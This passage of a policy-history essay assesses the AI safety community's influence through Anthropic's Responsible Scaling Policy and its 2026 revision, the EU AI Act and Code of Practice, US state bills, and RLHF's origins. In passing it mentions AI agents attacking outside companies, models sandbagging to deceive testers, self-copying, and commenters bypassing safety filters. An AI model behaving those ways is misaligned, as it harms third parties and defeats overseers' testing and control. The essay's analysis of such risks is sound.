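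He thinks the effect on coordination mattered at least as much. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers and keep the filters cheap to run as those systems changed. Customers complained when the filters blocked harmless requests, and some asked for exemptions. Partner companies that offer Anthropic's models had to run the same filters. This work needed help from people who had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. A public goal, with a Responsible Scaling Officer to pursue it across departments, made the work harder to neglect.

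This but-for claim is plausible because the filters cost money and annoyed customers, so a company guided only by its customers would have built something weaker. But a company afraid of being blamed for a bioweapon attack might have built something similar, and Anthropic says that some other companies have since introduced comparable filters. Many of the companies it probably means had safety policies of their own by then, so they don't show what a company without one would do. Karnofsky is unsure whether the filters were worth the effort.

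In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that the filters would do much to stop a serious attacker and thought anyone could get past them in roughly ten hours. His example turned out to involve sarin, a chemical weapon, while the ASL-3 protections at the time covered only biological ones. A member of the team that had found that weakness then reported a later bypass for biological weapons, which had taken about 40 hours and had since been patched by Anthropic. A narrower version of Karnofsky's claim still holds, that the policy made some kinds of misuse harder but not impossible.

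Karnofsky calls the effect on information security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff and capacity, which he thinks was good. It also focused security work on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave the company's servers. He suspects this took effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it required stopping a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. Karnofsky thinks this was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic would probably have met the easier interpretation without the new limits on data.

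The higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, created worse problems because people generally understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that it would amount to a pause. Concluding that a model had reached those capabilities would therefore have severely damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he was not a neutral judge.

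A related difficulty undermined the plan to use thresholds as an alarm for the rest of the world. METR's escape clause had assumed that a company would know when it had become dangerous and could convince others of this. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, but more than nine months later, after a costly controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

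Karnofsky concludes that a public target works when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares it to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. This means that the policy worked best where the necessary safety measures were achievable. But the community had designed it largely for cases where they would not be.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic published the new policy on 24 February 2026. It had previously described the RSP as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they didn't. It has removed that language.

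Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, but it now only recommends security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risks. It has replaced that threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

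In return, Anthropic will publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as non-binding, and grade its own progress towards them. It will also issue a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. An independent reviewer has to examine a report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the text.

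Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it after studying it more closely. They argue that Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had kept the promise and paused, and would have had a reason to play down the extra risk from its own models if it had kept the promise and used the escape clause. They thought dropping the promise openly was better than either, and had already considered a real pause unlikely. They still worry that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" and that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will cut their commitments without publishing anything in return.

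Critics inside the community were angrier, mostly about what they thought Anthropic had promised. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) that good RSPs were a concrete policy proposal, while campaigners for a pause had no coherent one. The title suggested that an RSP was a kind of pause. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, who could not then steer towards the Sirens. He compares Anthropic to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

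Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that announcing the change was more honest than quietly ignoring the old policy, and that almost nobody wants Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. He still thinks the change broke promises people had relied on and made later agreements between companies and governments harder, and he writes that from now on there are "no commitments, only statements of intent".

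Karnofsky replies that the text always allowed for revision, and that he never regarded a pause by one company as a main goal. He regrets that the first version gave a different impression, and says Anthropic is responsible for that. He also disputes that the company can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, since he began pushing for this change in February 2025 and it took a year. He thinks the old policy worked mainly because everyone in the company knew its leaders backed a public goal, and that embarrassment and poor performance reviews can provide much of the same pressure.

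Both sides may be right, because a promise can bind a company's employees without binding its leaders. Karnofsky's evidence concerns engineers and managers who would have had to explain themselves if the filters failed. A year is a long time for staff who want to ignore a rule, but it gives little protection against a chief executive who has decided the rule is a mistake.

How much credit the community loses for Anthropic's dropped promise to pause depends on how likely the company was to keep it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a pause at the right moment would have been worth 1,000 units and that Anthropic had a 5% chance of carrying it out. The community then loses 50 units of credit, not 1,000. Karnofsky believed that no leading company would stop for long on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI and Anthropic did halt some training for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, after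 their agents had attacked outside companies, but this was far shorter than the pause he feared. The community keeps whatever credit it earned for the protections against biological misuse, because those remain in place.

People who overestimated the chance of a pause have lost more. Habryka recalls people who thought it vital to beat China in AI telling him that China could not simply steal the models, because Anthropic had committed to security that would prevent it. If they planned around that commitment, the policy misled them about a danger it was supposed to reduce. The damage may have been limited, since another commenter, who had discussed such security with funders and policy groups, had never heard anyone cite the RSP as a reason to pursue it.

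### Did the policies take effort away from regulation?

Habryka's larger complaint is that the community largely wasted its effort on asking for conditional commitments, which would take effect only if models became dangerous. He thinks it should have campaigned for direct measures such as liability for harm caused by AI or a moratorium on building data centres. In 2023, he says, it had to choose between asking for these commitments and asking governments to slow AI down immediately, and it put most of its resources into the commitments, through evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research and jobs inside companies and governments. When challenged on "most", he put the share at around 60% of talent and funding, excluding work at the companies themselves.

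Habryka's 60% figure is an impression, which he introduced with "IDK". Karnofsky objects that work on evaluations began before the commitments, attracted more resources throughout, and has other uses. For example, testing whether a model can help make a bioweapon also helps governments that have no interest in an RSP. Another commenter pointed to research groups such as Redwood, which work on misalignment itself, and said that METR and Apollo had moved away from the strategy at least a year earlier.

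Barnes denied that METR had drawn many researchers away from technical safety. She said only two or three of its employees had left full-time jobs in the field to join. A commenter named 14 people at METR, including Barnes, who had been around the community for years. She conceded that her wording had overstated the point, but said that most of them had not held such jobs and that METR tries not to hire people away from other good work. Another commenter agreed that METR had done little harm to the supply of technical researchers, but said that Anthropic had done a great deal. Anyone assessing the harm done by frontier safety policies therefore has to decide whether to count the people who joined Anthropic partly because of its policy.

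Whether the effort was wasted also depends on what the alternative would have achieved. Karnofsky saw even less political appetite for slowing AI immediately than for conditional rules. Habryka replies that California's legislature took up a bill with direct liability, and that members of Congress have proposed moratoriums on data centres. But the licensing proposals of 2023 failed even though the community had fellows in the right Senate offices and the head of OpenAI on its side, so a larger campaign in Washington seems unlikely to have succeeded that year. It might have done better later, after the public had heard the case for several years.

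The strategy has also produced some law. California, New York and the EU now require leading developers to publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risk. Karnofsky grants that none of these laws comes close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause, and says lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. If so, the community gained most when it got a company to adopt a costly safeguard voluntarily, as with Anthropic's filters. Hubinger, who once defended RSPs as a better kind of pause, now says his case for them depended heavily on governments turning them into regulation, which he says has become extremely unlikely.

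## What did regulators and ethics researchers produce on their own?

The European Commission proposed its AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out and more than two years before Anthropic published its frontier safety policy. The Act is the best available test of what regulators do when the safety community isn't steering them. Comparing its dated drafts shows when each duty was added.

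### A law about products

The Commission sorted AI by use. It proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to set strict conditions for "high-risk" uses such as ranking job applicants or deciding who may cross a border. Most other AI would face few rules or none. The maker of a high-risk system would have to check it against the Act's requirements before selling it. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) traces this procedure to EU product safety law, which covers goods such as toys and lifts.

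*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) argues that the Act's weak point is its reliance on intended purpose. A toy maker knows that it is making a toy, but OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, ten months before the Act was proposed. Boine and Rolnick think lawmakers had the scandals of the previous few years in mind. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black people. The Cambridge Analytica scandal followed in 2018, over the firm's use of Facebook data to target voters. COMPAS and Cambridge Analytica both relied on fairly simple statistics, and the harm seemed to come from the data and the setting.

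The first draft also drew heavily on the ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group, as Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, points out in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023).

The safety community did have access. Jaan Tallinn sat on the 52-member expert group. Researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and a sister centre commented on the draft guidelines and the Commission's 2020 white paper, and spoke at one of its assemblies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risks, also sent comments. None of this had much effect on the proposal, which had no tests for dangerous capabilities and no rules for models without a specific purpose.

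### How general-purpose models got in

National governments, which amend EU laws through the Council, at first moved toward exempting general-purpose AI. In November 2021 Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed a clause under which general-purpose AI would not by itself trigger any duties. France took over in January and reversed this on 13 May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. Under its proposal, providers of general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses would have to meet many of the high-risk requirements. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reproduces the French reasoning, which was about sharing responsibility fairly between the firms that build such systems and the firms that build on them.

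The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had been asking for something like this. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published that March, listed general-purpose systems first among ten topics. On 1 May FLI published a paper arguing that software spreads to new uses faster than the EU can pass laws, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022). That was twelve days before the French text, and the Council of the EU (2022) dates the start of France's work on the draft to 11 January, so the May paper probably came too late to matter. The March recommendations could have reached the drafters in time, but nobody has produced a memo showing that they did.

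Others wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI for their own reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) itself cites ALLAI, a responsible-AI group that had warned that leaving these systems out could stifle innovation. Exempting Google and Microsoft would have left smaller European firms that adapted their models to bear the cost of compliance, and the European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign an industry letter asking for such an exemption. In the European Parliament, the Greens and the Left proposed treating any AI system with undetermined uses as high-risk.

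Corporate Europe Observatory also counted the meetings on AI that members of Parliament had reported by January 2023. Google had 28, the consumer organisation BEUC 18, European Digital Rights 11 and AlgorithmWatch 9. FLI was not among the top ten. Reporting is voluntary for most members, so the count is incomplete, but it doesn't suggest that FLI led the campaign.

The Council's officials agreed a text in late November 2022 that kept some duties for general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out the details later. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days afterwards. Boine and Rolnick's chronology shows the Council arguing about the gap in the Act a year before ChatGPT's release, although their introduction says ChatGPT made European policymakers notice it.

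### What ChatGPT changed

After ChatGPT, Parliament stopped deferring the question. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Members reported 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that month, the most of any month that year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Microsoft asked the Commission for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", which would have placed few duties on the makers of large models. In June, Parliament's final position dropped the high-risk label for general-purpose AI and set separate duties for a narrower class, foundation models.

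Ethics researchers were as insistent as FLI. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and others published a brief arguing that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and must not be exempt from the Act. More than 50 people and organisations signed it. Mark Surman, then president of the Mozilla Foundation, supported the brief and wanted lawmakers to focus on regulation without "being distracted by hype".

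Parliament's list of duties shows traces of both groups' influence. Developers would have had to examine their data for bias, reduce energy use, and address foreseeable risks to health, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have had to achieve appropriate levels of "corrigibility". In AI research, a corrigible system is one that does not resist correction or shutdown, and the term comes from a 2015 paper by researchers at MIRI and Oxford. A drafter might have meant only that developers should be able to fix mistakes, but an official with no exposure to the safety literature would be unlikely to choose that word.

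The rules were then nearly dropped. Social Europe reported that French, German and Italian officials met technology companies in October, and that Germany's economy minister called for "innovation-friendly regulation". According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), President Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as the French start-up Mistral. In November the three governments proposed that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves, with only a model card, a short document describing a model, being compulsory. Ethics researchers had invented model cards four years earlier.

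Negotiators reached a deal on the EU AI Act on 9 December 2023. Under the Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Centre for Future Generations notes that this threshold is ten times lower than the one in Biden's executive order.

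The preamble to the final Act names the risks that legislators had in mind for this tier, including help with chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves. It also repeats the Bletchley Declaration's words about control and alignment, so any credit the community earned for the subject of the British summit partly extends to this passage.

Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Commission's draft, blames ChatGPT for the rushed additions. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that he told the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that ChatGPT created enormous time pressure and fuelled "apocalyptic scenarios". The article connects these scenarios to FLI's letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development and to a 2023 speech in which Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke of extinction. Mazzini now doubts that AI technology should be regulated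 at all, so he has some reason to blame alarm for the result. A reader replied that ChatGPT was not the only factor.

The EU would almost certainly have covered general-purpose AI without the safety community, since a member state and several parties had proposed it before ChatGPT was released. But the Act would probably have had only one tier of rules for these models, close to what AI Now and the consumer groups wanted. The second tier includes a threshold based on the number of operations used in training and a duty to assess the risk that a model copies itself, and fear of monopoly or copyright infringement doesn't lead to either.

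### Who wrote the safety chapter

The Act states the second tier's duties in a few lines, so the Commission's AI Office commissioned a Code of Practice to explain how companies could comply. According to Farrell and Emborg's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the AI Office and a wide range of stakeholders produced the Code, which was published in July 2025. Emborg works for FLI, which also runs the website that hosts the guide.

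Independent experts chaired the drafting groups, and nine of them wrote the chapter on safety and security. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards. His deputies were Daniel Privitera, who runs an AI policy nonprofit in Berlin, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had advised the British government while it set up its institute. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament known for criticising the power of technology companies, chaired the group on governance, with Markus Anderljung of GovAI as a deputy. Matthias Samwald, a medical AI researcher in Vienna, led the group on risk assessment. The community had more influence on the drafting than on any earlier stage of the Act, but did not control it.

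The chapter looks like a frontier safety policy turned into official guidance, except that a company must also send the AI Office a report on each model. The company must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must also try to prevent a model from deceiving its testers, for example by performing badly on purpose. Discrimination is not on the compulsory list of dangers, an omission much like the one British ethics researchers complained about at Bletchley.

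Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the Act itself. The frameworks were a foundation for the Code, but the Act's main structure predates all of them. The two researchers also have an interest in the claim. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says its staff gave expert input to AI companies writing safety policies and to governments writing public policy, and Freund leads its risk management team. This overlap also makes the claim more plausible, because GovAI staff could pass ideas from companies to governments.

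Companies shaped the Code as well. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that large technology companies pressed the Commission to weaken the Code. It also reported that the American government wrote to object. Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, not those on transparency and copyright. It apparently objected less to the safety duties, perhaps because it had already written a safety policy.

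The Act lets the AI Office order a developer to reduce a risk from one of these models or, in extreme cases, to withdraw the model. The Office can also fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, as The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown* explains. Companies don't yet have to follow the rules for high-risk uses, which are the oldest part of the Act and owe nothing to the safety community. The EU has postponed those rules from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

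### What ethics researchers gave to practice

Ethics researchers have one piece of evidence of their own influence that is stronger than any the safety community has. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. None of the programs misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

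The next year Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested the same companies again, along with two that *Gender Shades* had not named. All three original companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, the two added companies, still misclassified 31% and 23% of those women. The difference suggests, but doesn't prove, that public criticism caused much of the improvement. The companies weren't chosen at random, and the first three may have learned to do well on this particular set of faces.

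Other consequences are harder to attribute. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police within days. These decisions came in the weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd, so the protests that followed probably determined their timing. The companies knew from the research which product to stop selling. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using the technology a year earlier, in May 2019.

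The same circle of researchers developed several kinds of documents that are now routine. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which record how a dataset was collected and what it should be used for. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, which state a model's intended uses and limits and report its accuracy separately for different groups of people. AI Now promoted impact assessments in 2018, in which a public agency examines a system's likely effects before using it. Canada made a version compulsory for federal departments in 2019, and the AI Act now requires some organisations to assess effects on fundamental rights.

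Developers later extended the ethics researchers' model cards into system cards, which describe a whole product and its safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, cites the model card work as an inspiration and discusses bias, privacy and disinformation. It also reports that the Alignment Research Center, part of the AI safety community, tested for autonomous replication.

The US framework for managing AI risk is a similar mixture, but much less of it came from the safety community. Congress ordered it in a law enacted in January 2021, and NIST published it two years later. Its list of what makes AI trustworthy includes fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, and its companion playbook refers users to model cards and datasheets. NIST also advised organisations to safely stop developing or deploying a system that presented an unacceptable risk, and gave catastrophic risk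 as an example. Anthony Barrett and other researchers in Berkeley had urged NIST to cover catastrophes, so they may have influenced this advice. But stopping when the risk is unacceptable is ordinary risk management, and NIST published the advice eight months before Anthropic's policy.

NIST did not name the capability at which an organisation should stop, and ethics researchers hadn't asked for that either. Tests of whether a model could escape control, limits tied to the results of those tests, and protection of a model's weights from theft came into policy mainly through the safety community.

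### The American states

California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, came from the safety community more directly than any measure in Europe. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it with three sponsoring organisations: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on incomes and corporate power. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a safety plan, yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and it would have let the attorney general sue them over a catastrophe.

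OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators removed a proposed new regulator and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic's chief executive then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. Microsoft had made a similar case to the Commission.

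Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, largely on their recommendations, and Encode and Economic Security California Action were again among the sponsors. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risk and follow it, and to report serious incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's liability provisions, compulsory audits and shutdown requirement.

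What remained was close to what the leading companies already did. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic now publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Legislators borrowed the form of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the enforceable document is the compliance framework, so Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without breaking any law.

New York's RAISE Act was also weakened. In June 2025 its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, got a version through the legislature that would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. Illinois legislators have also taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

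American legislators have regulated AI without the safety community's encouragement. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by high-risk AI, then postponed its effective date. In October 2025 California adopted rules for companion chatbots after parents blamed the chatbots for teenagers' suicides. California would probably have several AI laws today without the safety community, but it is hard to see who else would have brought Wiener a bill about models that cost $100 million to train.

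### Barnett, China and the appetite for regulation

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who has long written on the effective altruism and rationalist forums, argued that the community had underestimated how others would respond to AI risk. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), published on the day the Bletchley summit opened, he wrote that many stories about AI catastrophe assume "an inattentive humanity" that ignores the danger until it is too late. He pointed to Biden's executive order, the summit, the statement on extinction risk, the letter calling for a pause and hearings in Congress, all of which came when AI had done relatively little harm. The timing suggested to him that new language models had prompted this response, "rather than any special push from EAs" (effective altruists). He advised the community to worry less about whether regulation would happen and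 more about whether it would be good.

The community produced some of this evidence itself, which weakens it. FLI organised the letter, and the Center for AI Safety organised the statement that helped to justify the summit. Another forum user told Barnett that these things had not "just happened", and suggested looking at places where few people worried about extinction, such as the EU, whose Act came first, and China.

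China's rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Its rules for synthetic images, audio and text followed in January 2023 and required providers to label deepfakes. Rules for generative AI took effect that August. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must pass a security assessment, use lawful training data, and avoid content that threatens state power or "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard describes how to test for such content, with at least 2,000 questions and a pass rate of 90% or more. There is little sign that Western safety groups influenced any of these rules. They show that a government can require testing before release without caring about extinction, although the tests are mostly for forbidden speech.

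China is an imperfect control case. As early as 2019, a white paper from its information security standards committee raised the possibility of algorithms improving themselves. In 2024, after China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, the same committee published a voluntary framework warning that AI might copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from humans. Chinese scientists may have reached that view by themselves, or they may have picked up some of it abroad.

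Barnett's claim is right about the amount of regulation, and he didn't promise that it would be good. But he did forecast a 60–90% chance that the United States would, before 2035, adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. This was partly an answer to Oliver Habryka, who doubted that governments would adopt any testing system that could withstand a model trying to fool it. Eight years remain, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets such a requirement. The EU's Code does address models that deceive their testers, and several of the people who wrote that chapter came from the community. This is one case, but it suggests that the detailed rules Barnett expected by default needed someone to write them.

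Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, made a related criticism after Biden's order. He thought the most pessimistic people in the community had been far too gloomy about governance before ChatGPT, and said he had told them so at the time. He argued that people take AI risk seriously in proportion to how seriously they take human-level AI, so the wave of interest in regulation could not have come before ChatGPT. He also regretted having been too pessimistic about OpenAI's strategy of releasing models gradually, and acknowledged a conflict of interest on that point.

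If Ngo is right, ChatGPT deserves much of the credit for regulation, and the community's earlier pessimism about policy left fewer good proposals ready when governments finally asked. Someone who replied to him recalled being pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, mainly because people were seeking positions of power without knowing what they would do with them. The European record partly fits this, since much of the field was not engaged with the Act, although FLI had a specific request in 2022.

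Ngo also argued that outsiders undervalue the people working in Washington, because those people contribute to measures such as executive orders in ways that nobody else can see and that they can't discuss. That may well be true, but any lobbyist could make a similar claim, so it can't count for much until some of the documents become public.

### Which duties would exist anyway

The table sorts the main duties in force or on the books by whether someone outside the safety community was already asking for them.

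| Duty | Where | Who wanted it besides the safety community | Would it exist without the community? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on high-risk uses such as hiring | EU | Commission, rights groups, ethics researchers | Yes |
| Labels on AI-generated content | EU, China | Chinese regulators, consumer groups | Yes |
| Documentation of general-purpose models and their training data | EU | Ethics researchers, copyright holders, smaller firms | Yes |
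| Reports of serious incidents | EU, California, New York | Cybersecurity and product safety officials | Probably, but later and less focused on frontier models |
| Protection for employees who warn of catastrophic risk | California | Labour and whistleblower groups | Perhaps, as part of a general law |
| Tests for help with weapons and hacking | EU | Security agencies | Probably, a few years later |
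| A published plan for catastrophic risk | EU, California, New York | Companies that already had one | Probably not |
| Assessment of loss of control | EU | Hardly anyone | Very unlikely |
| Special duties for models above a threshold of training operations | EU, California, New York | Hardly anyone | Very unlikely |

The last row is the least certain of the confident ones. A regulator who wanted to spare small firms might have chosen training operations as a simple measure of size, although turnover or number of users would have been more familiar. The EU's earlier law on large online platforms, for example, counts users. The published plan is also debatable, because companies that feared stricter rules might have offered vaguer plans, like IBM's, even if METR had never existed.

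## Would firms have adopted alignment techniques for commercial reasons?

Nearly every company that sells a chatbot uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or something close to it, though no law requires it. Members of the AI safety community did much of the early work on RLHF, and it looks like one of their clearest successes, but companies so keen to have it might well have developed it themselves.

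### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to do whatever raises its score, called the reward. Some goals are hard to turn into a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. In their method, a person compared examples of the program's behaviour, and the program worked out a score from those choices.

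An agent acts in a simulated world and produces short clips of its behaviour. A person watches two clips at a time, each lasting a second or two, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains to get high scores from it. If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

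$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The gap between two chess players' Elo ratings similarly predicts who will win.

The reward model saves human time. An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, but the reward model can score all of it after learning from human feedback on a small sample. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour to give. When the researchers instead spent two hours writing a reward by hand, the flip was clumsier.

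### From backflips to chatbots

The stated motive for the method in 2017 was safety. Christiano and five colleagues cited Bostrom and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on the danger that a system's objectives will not match human values, and OpenAI called the method a step towards safe AI. Four of the six worked at OpenAI or went on to lead work there, and DeepMind's safety team collaborated. Christiano belonged to the AI safety community on any reasonable definition. The podcast host Daniel Filan later introduced him as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI made humanity's future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

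Researchers had been training programs on human ratings or rankings since at least 2011, and Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they followed the same basic approach as an algorithm from 2012. The 2012 algorithm handled small problems and machines that could move in four independent ways, while the 2017 version handled Atari video games and simulated robots with dozens of independent movements.

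In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, posted in January 2023, Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to prove them wrong because his more ambitious schemes, in which AI systems would help people judge work they could not judge alone, all depended on learning from human judgement. The safety community's distinctive contribution at this stage was probably its willingness to try an old idea on a larger scale before there was any money in it.

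Christiano wanted to move on to language models straight away, but a mid-2017 prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who later joined Britain's AI Safety Institute, started a larger team at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reported the team's first results with GPT-2. After the model was trained on 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its continuations of stories to the original model's 86% of the time. Summaries took 60,000 comparisons and went less well, because the model learned to copy whole sentences from the article. The judges may have liked copied sentences because they were quick to check.

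Other researchers were close to the same method that year. Böhm, Gao and colleagues, at universities in Darmstadt and Israel, trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries, then used reinforcement learning to train a summariser (*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, 2019). They did this because the usual automatic measure, which counts word sequences shared with a reference summary, barely distinguished good summaries from mediocre ones. Human raters judged that more than half of the summaries it scored as good were not. Ziegler and colleagues described this as concurrent work.

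In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at MIT trained chatbots on preferences inferred from people's conversations. OpenAI's team borrowed one of the main components of its method from them, a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from ordinary language. So by 2019, academics who wanted better summaries and livelier chatbots had most of the components of OpenAI's method, though not its computing power or its large language models.

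OpenAI then turned to summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) produced summaries that people preferred to ones written by humans. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the whole range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent to GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on a web page, not to do what a user asks.

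About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to each request, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 to score well with the reward model, and called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

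### Why companies wanted obedient models

Ouyang and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the extra expense of aligning a model and any ability it loses as a result, and they warn that companies might not adopt a technique with a high tax. The tax was low for RLHF. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. RLHF made the model worse on some standard tests, but the team reversed most of the decline by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. They concluded that, for the tasks their customers cared about, investing more in alignment was more cost-effective than training a bigger model.

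*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a post on a personal page hosted by the MIT Media Lab, made the same point more bluntly, saying that even people who cared only about what models could do should be interested. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for customers who built products on its models.

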